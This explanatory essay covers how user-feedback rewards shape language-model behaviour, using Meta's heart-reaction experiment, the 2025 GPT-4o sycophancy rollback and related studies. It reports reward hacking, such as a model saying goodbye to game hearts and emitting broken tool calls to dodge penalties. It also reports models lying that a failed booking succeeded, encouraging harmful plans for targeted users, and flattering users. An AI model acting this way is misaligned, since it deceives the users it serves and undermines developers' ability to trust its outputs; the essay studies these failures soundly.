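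Some experiments suggest that restraint can also come from the starting model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improved reasoning without weakening safety. Those rewards presumably had little to do with safety, so the models must have kept much of their caution from earlier training. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about a different trait. It trained models to describe a problem before solving it, without revealing the solution. Penalizing descriptions that revealed the solution raised one model's AIME 2025 score by 6.7 points, and the paper concludes that the trait must be "actively maintained during RL, not merely inherited from initialization". However, that score doesn't measure how often the trait disappeared.

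The best evidence that a reward can restrain sycophancy comes from Shapira and colleagues' sampling test. They sampled several responses from the same unchanged model and chose the one the reward model scored highest. On prompts where the reward model favored correction, this lowered sycophancy. The test does not show that a reward restrained sycophancy in any particular product.

An obvious check is to measure how often the starting model flatters. If it does so 10% of the time and the trained model 0.2% of the time, something in reinforcement learning reduced the flattery. But if both rates are 0.2%, perhaps no reward affects flattery, or perhaps other components favor it by 0.15 and the primary reward cancels them out. In the second case, weakening the primary reward would increase flattery.

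An ablation could distinguish these two explanations. The developer would repeat the run with the same starting model, prompts and other rewards, but stop the primary reward from responding to flattery. For example, another model could remove the flattery from each response before the primary reward scores it. If the starting model alone keeps flattery down, the rate should stay at about 0.2%. If the primary reward has been canceling out the other components, the rate should rise to about 3.9% with a β of 0.05. Each version would need several runs, because variation between runs could hide a difference of this size. Removing the primary reward entirely would be simpler, but the result would be harder to interpret because the model would change in many other ways that might affect how often it flatters.

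## User reactions as a training reward

A thumbs-up records one person's approval of a response at one moment. Suppose a model wrongly tells a user that their sorting program is ready to release. The user presses thumbs-up, and a week later the program crashes on an empty list. The approval stays in the training data, and a reward model trained on many such cases will tend to favor reassurance.

In 2025, Meta published an experiment on its own chatbot in which the developers changed only the weight on a reward of this kind. The experiment shows the side effects of one component more clearly than any of the recipes described earlier.

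### Who reacts, and when

Users rarely react to a chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart, called a Love reaction, on about 0.1% of its messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of turns in Cider Chat, a coding assistant, and in only 2% of conversations. A missing reaction is therefore little evidence of what the user thought. Meta nevertheless gives every message without a heart the label 0 in its training data, whether the user disliked it or was satisfied and moved on.

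The people who react, and the conversations they react to, are also unrepresentative. On Meta AI, hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, mostly people who had submitted feedback. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly through technical forums, so these figures may reflect the recruitment as much as who gives feedback.

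Unhappy users may also leave, which would inflate satisfaction measured among those who remain. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates this effect for an assistant that satisfies 60% of its users. If a bad experience lowers the probability of returning by 0.3, a survey of active users would show 68% satisfaction.

The timing of reactions also introduces biases. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users often ignore an early clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up scores long answers higher than questions. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common.

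They found two other biases that concern the conversation more than the response. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognizing the topic. It can also pick up on satisfaction that the user expressed earlier. Under GRPO, a bonus for the topic or the user's earlier satisfaction cancels out because all rollouts for a prompt share it, but a preference for farewells or long answers does not cancel out.

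### Changing one weight

Meta chose hearts partly because they predict whether people keep using the product. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their messages on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to react and to return.

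Han and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on one million examples. Each contained a response, up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and a label for whether the user had sent a heart. About 0.1% of ordinary messages receive a heart, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. On later conversations, the model scored a message with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognizing the kinds of conversation in which users send hearts, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same prompt.

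They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgments. The weight on the Love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward scored responses to its own set of prompts, so no response received both a Love score and a safety score. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and training reinforced the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then randomly assigned live users to the three versions, and each version answered at least one million prompts.

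| Result | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

A million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts at a rate of 0.1%, so the increases amount to roughly 100 and 280 extra hearts. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase is 0.7% to 18.7%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many prompts. The 28% increase is much more certain than the smaller one.

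Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a preference score is arbitrary. If the scores are ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the answer from the model without the Love reward about 56% of the time. The gap of 0.07 at the lower weight would mean about 52%, which is a small loss of helpfulness.

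The cause of the drop is less clear. Han and colleagues found that the Love and helpfulness scores generally rose together, and attribute the loss to a limited optimization budget. With a Love weight of 0.3, helpfulness has 54% of the total nominal weight instead of 70%, so the model may have become less helpful because it received less training on helpfulness, even if the two goals don't conflict. The experiment didn't include a fourth run with the same extra weight on an unrelated reward, which would help to show whether the drop came from reduced training on helpfulness or from a conflict between the goals.

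The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The developers had not anticipated the goodbyes, but they had anticipated a problem with response length. Length changed by no more than 2% because they had checked that the Love reward was only weakly correlated with it (0.10).

### Where the goodbyes came from

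In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often send a heart as they leave, and the chatbot's last message to them often contains a farewell. The reward model learned this correlation, so during reinforcement learning the policy could raise its score by saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

In one example, a user returned to an earlier conversation with a greeting, and a high-scoring response was to say that it had been nice chatting and wish them a wonderful day. The model with the highest Love weight sometimes said "bye" on every turn, even when the user typed gibberish. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, presumably because a question keeps the conversation open.

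The extra goodbyes can explain very little of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of receiving a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. An unwanted habit can therefore become about four times as common while contributing almost nothing to the number developers are trying to raise.

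Reward hacking can also spread before anyone reading sample conversations notices it. Han and colleagues saw none at a weight of 0.1, but counting the word "bye" showed that it was already almost three times as common as in the baseline.

The reward predicted changes in hearts well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which they had trained directly on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. The reward was still a reasonable guide after training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two new models, while hearts from live users rose by 9.7% and 28%.

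A more accurate predictor of hearts would probably not have prevented the goodbyes, because users really do react to farewells with hearts more often. The problem was treating a heart as a measure of a good answer. Han and colleagues also found that the Love reward was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style. They recommend that decisions about which models to release use it only alongside separate checks, such as for factuality and safety. For future training, they suggest giving the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high.

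An experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests that the reward may not be responsible for every change in a model's behavior. They removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so the reward could not favor emojis directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of the conversations in its prompts. Meta's Love reward came with its own prompts from real users, and when the reward's weight was 0, those prompts presumably had no influence either. The difference from the baseline may therefore reflect both the reward and its prompts. The reward is still the more likely cause, because farewells and hearts were linked in the data.

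### A deliberate restraint that fell short

Users seldom send a heart when a model refuses a request, even if the refusal is correct, so the Love reward penalized valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to remove such examples from the Love reward's training data, but this helped only marginally. They decided against heavy filtering because it might have introduced other biases, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

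This restraint was planned, unlike the accidental ones in the previous section, but it didn't fully work. Safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% at the lower Love weight and 12.7% at the higher one. The paper gives no error bars for these rates, and an increase this small could partly reflect variation between training runs. But one would expect a reward that penalizes refusals to increase violations, and the rise fits poorly with the paper's claim that training maintained safety.

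The design may explain why the restraint was incomplete. The safety reward scored only adversarial prompts, so when a risky request appeared among the Love prompts, nothing in the response's score offset the penalty for refusing. The safety reward also lost relative influence, since its weight stayed at 0.3 while its share of the total weight fell from 30% to 23% at the highest Love weight.

### From goodbyes to manipulation

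In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown that training on approval can produce much worse behavior than a habit of saying goodbye, which is mostly a nuisance. Using simulated rather than real users, they repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on the conversations that these users rated most positively and most negatively. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

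In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support harmful plans, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It could learn a separate response for each group because the conversation contained clues about what kind of person was asking.

Adding safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the policy in the booking setting stopped lying about the ticket and instead tried to talk users out of the trip. The original model and the one that targeted 2% of users showed no difference on tests of sycophancy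 and toxicity.

Because the users were simulated, it is hard to say how often this would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic and argue that the results matter if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful responses.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence that real users rate potentially harmful conversations more favorably than average. The researchers classified more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to do so received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People can penalize a harm only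 once they notice it, and the share was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or messages and seemed to regret it.

These ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering responses much. The preference model rewarded such responses less than the raw ratings would suggest, but a developer could not rely on it to limit these responses if another reward began to favor them.

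The warmer tone that Meta's users rewarded may also make models less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that making models warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the prompt included the user's belief. The study did not train models on user reactions.

### The signal determines the habit

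Other user signals have led to different behavior. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several on a social chatbot. Optimizing for whether the user replied produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provoking people gets them to answer. A signal that combined joy with the length of the user's reply or conversation cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

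Cursor, which trains its coding model Composer on live user interactions, had the opposite of Meta's problem with questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose reward for code it hadn't written, so at one point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It also learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

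Meta's users tended to send hearts when a conversation ended, so rewarding hearts discouraged the model from asking questions, while Cursor's scoring made questions a safe choice. To predict the effect of a user signal, a developer has to know how the model is scored when it does something other than answer, such as ask a question, refuse or fail.

### The case for listening to users

Han and colleagues' main argument for user feedback is that annotators don't represent users. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines, while users have their own goals and know better whether an answer helped them. A developer who optimizes only for annotators may produce a model that follows the guidelines well but that users find unhelpful.

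Annotators' judgments are noisy too. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the same pairs of responses for how engaging they were. Their trained reward models, which scored one response at a time, matched a randomly chosen annotator's judgment only 59% to 60% of the time, hardly more often than an untrained model did. The trained models matched about 71% of the time on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

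User feedback can also improve accuracy. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' reports of false statements with other labeled data to train reward models that reduced GPT-4's tendency to make things up. A report that identifies a false statement is more useful for this purpose than a heart, which gives no reason. But even detailed feedback doesn't always help. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the content of users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

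User feedback may also be blamed too much for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every saved checkpoint of models with fully open training, and concludes that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier evidence was mixed, since one study found sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, but the result didn't hold for OpenAI's base models. Neither finding rules out a harmful effect from users' reactions to a product, which differ from the annotated comparisons that developers normally use in preference training. In Williams and colleagues' political setting, the model was already highly sycophantic before training on user feedback, and became more so.

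Nie and colleagues decided that predicted user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, citing the biases described above and the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model scored that version's answers above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but in live tests a measure of the depth of user engagement fell by 2.9%. They now use predicted thumbs-up and predicted replies only to help rank candidate responses for supervised fine-tuning, and rely mainly on annotators for the reward. This limits how strongly training can push the model towards winning users' approval, but a friendly farewell that ranks highly can still become a training example.

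## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This made user reactions a direct reward in reinforcement learning, an approach that Nie and colleagues later rejected. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two explanations, and in the second it blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

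### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on May 2, gives the fuller explanation. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, as Fortune reported.

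The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected a well-known example from Reddit, in which a user proposed a joke business selling "shit on a stick". GPT-4o called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius" and, by the user's account, recommended investing $30,000 in it.

Other examples were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Screenshots can't show how common these responses were, and neither of OpenAI's posts gives a rate.

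### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, it runs supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Its engineers often test many small adjustments independently, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model for launch. With ten adjustments, they would test each one alone and then all ten together, which covers 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

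The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users. The version that did best, known internally as HH, became the April release.

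The update included changes "to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, which had likely amplified the shift.

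On this account, the incident resembles the earlier invented example in which two changes are safe separately but not together. But OpenAI doesn't explain how the primary reward lost influence. The company may have lowered that reward's weight, or adding another reward may have diluted its effect. It is even less clear how memory and fresher data, which aren't obviously rewards, would have weakened the primary reward's influence. Fresher data might have changed the prompts that the primary reward scored, or made the model more likely to flatter before reinforcement learning began.

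OpenAI gave a simpler explanation in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the later post says the April update introduced an additional reward based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, for example to choose training examples. The difference matters because a developer would investigate a new reward differently from a heavier weight on an old one.

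OpenAI hasn't published the weights or described the primary signal. It also hasn't explained how it turned ratings into rewards or which other changes "among others" covers. It has released no ablations and hasn't said how much each change affected sycophancy on its own.

### Why the checks failed

OpenAI describes four kinds of check that applied to the update.

| Check | What it covered | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
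|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries | An ordinary user who receives flattery is not a malicious user |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model | Users can like flattery |
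| Expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some said it felt "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they partly measured what OpenAI had trained the model to do. A model rewarded for responses that earn a thumbs-up will probably get more thumbs-ups than the old one, whether or not its answers are better. Meta's developers found that training on heart reactions had made their model less helpful, which they could see only because they scored helpfulness separately.

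People may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so usage data may be less independent than it seems. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

Accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch decision. OpenAI's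 statement could still be technically correct if the discussion never became a formal test finding.

OpenAI has admitted that launching the model was "the wrong call". It already had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but they weren't yet part of the deployment process. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

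### Was it really the combination?

OpenAI reported that each change looked beneficial by itself, but without a sycophancy evaluation, the separate tests couldn't show whether a change increased sycophancy. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have looked beneficial because users liked the flattery it produced.

Several people who have described the incident put most of the blame on that reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI examined the ingredients of HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, answered questions on Reddit shortly after the rollback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that she also described giving too much weight to short-term feedback as a mistake. (Georgetown Law's brief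 quotes her as saying that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" in using feedback. VentureBeat connects those words with earlier attempts to reduce hallucinations, so they are doubtful evidence about the April reward.)

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model was too easy to overoptimize. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize for the simplest one. Liu and colleagues' experiments with a length reward showed a similar tendency, though "always" is too strong. Lambert also quotes the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who give thumbs ratings are judging answers to their own prompts, whereas a developer can ask annotators to judge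 answers to other people's prompts.

This explanation overlaps with OpenAI's, because adding a large thumbs-based reward can both favor flattery and dilute the primary reward. The two accounts differ on whether the new data and memory changes were also needed to cause the sycophancy. If the thumbs-based reward was enough, removing it alone should have solved the problem.

Memory is a weaker explanation. OpenAI says user memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. Lambert points out that such effects are hard to test, because OpenAI would need evaluations for many kinds of users and their stored histories. Still, the company fixed the immediate problem by restoring an older model, and neither post mentions withdrawing the memory feature. If ChatGPT kept the feature throughout, memory could explain the sudden change only in combination with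 the new model.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that people reacted badly when they saw how ChatGPT's memory feature described them, for instance as having "narcissistic tendencies", The Decoder reported. He said this led to "extreme sycophancy RLHF", meaning training on human preferences that made the model flattering, and that turning memory off afterwards wouldn't undo it. His account describes a deliberate choice, while Jang said the behavior was unintentional. His remarks don't establish when this training took place, so they may concern earlier versions of the model.

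The system prompt was also suspected of causing the sycophancy, and OpenAI replaced it as a temporary workaround. After the first fix, OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Leaked copies showed that the old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison, who published the comparison, later added that OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" instruction wasn't the cause, and others had noticed that it was in the prompt well before the update.

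A launch process that favors models users like could also have made the model more sycophantic, even without a faulty reward. Suppose five candidates differ at random in how much users like them. The most liked will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's mean, and if flattery is part of what users like, it will probably flatter more than average. Choosing among the candidates can't add flattery that none of them has, but the effect could accumulate over several updates if engineers build each new recipe on the last winner.

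Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the April update. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. The April changes can therefore explain at most the increase in sycophancy from GG to HH, and the rest must have had an earlier cause.

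An experiment could separate most of these explanations. OpenAI named three changes, and turning each one on or off gives eight recipes. The company could train a model on each recipe, ideally several times, and measure sycophancy before users choose between the models. If the thumbs-based reward was sufficient, all four recipes that include it should produce far more sycophantic models than the other four. If OpenAI's account is right, the reward should have only a modest effect alone and a much larger one alongside the other changes. The rejected candidates could provide evidence with less work, since their recipes already differed slightly from HH's.

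Based on the public evidence, the reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed a large share of the increase in sycophancy, since its expected effect matches what happened and OpenAI singled it out. The claim that it took a combination of changes is plausible but untested. The launch process best explains why OpenAI released the model even though some testers had doubts about it.

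### Critics and OpenAI's promises

Critics disagree about whether the sycophancy was a technical error or a consequence of commercial priorities. Georgetown Law's brief argues for the second view, saying that OpenAI optimized for immediate gratification and released the update prematurely. It cites departures from the company's safety teams and shorter safety testing in the preceding months. These facts are relevant to how carefully OpenAI reviewed its models, but they don't establish what caused the sycophancy.

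Lambert thinks the update was an error. He argues that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it improved its evaluations, and says that leading people who train model behavior at several laboratories aren't thinking about user retention at all. That may be true of the people who design rewards, but managers can still favor retention when they choose which model to release.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks return visits because it takes them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. She described the aim as "healthy engagement". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

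After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
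- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise addresses the most serious failure, because it would let testers' doubts stop a release. But most of the listed promises are about catching a bad model after training. For training itself, OpenAI promised in its April 29 post to refine "core training techniques" and give long-term user satisfaction more weight when using feedback. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward or to run ablations on new combinations of signals. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification.

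### Sycophancy in later models

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, and made that score a reward signal in training (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI could monitor and adjust this signal, rather than relying on a primary reward that happened to discourage sycophancy, as it had with GPT-4o.

| Model | Sycophancy score in offline tests (lower is better) |
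|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

The fast model's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and the reasoning model's was 72% lower. In early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The baseline was the latest GPT-4o, so these figures don't show how either model compares with the withdrawn version.

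OpenAI also doesn't say whether similar graders produced the training reward and the test scores. If they did, some of the improvement might come from sycophantic responses that the grader misses. The reductions in real conversations are better evidence than the offline scores because the prompts were live, but a shared grader would miss the same kinds of sycophancy in both.

This kind of training might also hide the problem instead of removing it. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that replacing obvious flattery with a subtler kind is a large improvement in the short term. But he worries that a model trained this way learns to flatter people without their noticing, which is more dangerous, and he argues that targeting one bad behavior won't work in the long term. After the April rollback, VentureBeat quoted a related argument from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence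 Research Institute, an AI safety organization, that GPT-4o had attracted attention because it was so bad at sycophancy and that AI would someday be capable of sycophancy that is harder to detect. Neither argument is evidence that this has happened in GPT-5, though Williams and colleagues saw a comparable shift in their simulated booking task.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in this area. This measure covers more than sycophancy, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI let people choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

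An independent test suggests that OpenAI's models are somewhat sycophantic, but not unusually so. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared how ten models responded to people describing conflicts at work and in their personal lives. GPT-5.4 ranked low to middle for sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most. Personal conflicts tended to produce more sycophancy than work conflicts, which is a concern because OpenAI says many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

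*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, with 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages, adapting to the model's replies and often pushing for a particular answer. In one scenario, a user is anxious about a performance review and wants help justifying manipulated test data. Another language model then grades the whole conversation. It scores sycophancy separately from how well the model acknowledges the user's feelings, so that ordinary sympathy doesn't count as giving in.

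Pulipaka and colleagues chose scenarios that were likely to cause failures, partly by building two versions of each and favoring one that a DeepSeek model failed. Their results therefore don't show how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use. Sustained pressure tended to make the eight widely used models they tested give in to the user. Instructions to prioritize accuracy tended to make the models' replies cold or dismissive, much as people complained GPT-5's were.

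## Entanglement and feedback loops between training stages

OpenAI tested the parts of its April 2025 update separately, then released a combination that flattered people. Google engineers had described this kind of surprise ten years earlier in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which explains why machine learning products are quick to build but hard to change. ("Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that a quick solution creates later.) The paper doesn't cover reward signals, so the parallels with post-training are analogies that don't appear in it.

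### Changing anything changes everything

The paper's best-known idea, that "changing anything changes everything", had appeared in an earlier workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014). When the distribution of one input signal changes, the weights a model puts on all the others may change too. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings, sampling method or choice of data.

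Reward blends can have this property. In the earlier example of four code reviews, adding a predicted thumbs-up cut the rubric grader's effective weight from 1 to 0.71, although nobody had changed the grader. But "everything" is an exaggeration. When Liu and colleagues halved the weight on their plain length reward, the share of overlong answers changed by less than a percentage point. The principle is a good reason not to assume that a change stays local, but we can't use it to predict how large the side effects will be.

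One remedy that Sculley and colleagues discuss is to train separate models and combine their outputs, which often works because the models make different errors. But they note that improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors are more like those of the others.

Improving one reward model could make its average with another less accurate. Suppose a developer averages two reward models whose errors are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The error of the average has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) / 2, or 0.71. A new version of the first model lowers its own standard deviation to 0.9, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.6 with the second model's, perhaps because both learned from users' ratings. The standard deviation for the average rises to √(0.81 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.9) / 2, or 0.85, although a developer who tested the new model by itself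 would see only an improvement.

### Corrections, hidden users and loops

A correction cascade begins when a developer has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different problem. Rather than solve it from scratch, the developer trains a second model to correct the first model's output. This saves time at first, but the correction depends on the first model's mistakes. After a few such layers, improving any single component can make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock.

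Suppose a preference model adds 0.10 to an answer's score for every 100 words of padding, and the developer cancels this with a length penalty of 0.10 per 100 words. Later, another team retrains the preference model on pairs of answers of similar length, and the bias disappears. Because the penalty remains, training now favors cutting 100 useful words whenever they add less than 0.10 to the score. Sculley and colleagues describe the general problem, in which a model has adapted to a miscalibrated signal and an unannounced fix to that signal disrupts the model. They suggest using a frozen copy of the signal until someone has vetted the new version, though the copy may become out of date.

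Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge, for instance by reading its logs. A reinforcement learning run logs many scored responses. If another team uses the highest-scoring ones for supervised fine-tuning, a change to the reward also changes that team's dataset, perhaps without either team realizing it. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or formal service agreements because, without these, engineers working to a deadline will use whatever signal is most convenient.

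In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it will later train on. Rejection sampling creates such a loop on purpose, as when DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on filtered responses from an earlier stage of its training. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" suggests reducing the effects of these loops by adding some randomness to the selection or keeping part of the data away from the model's influence. For a chatbot, that part could be examples people wrote without a model's help.

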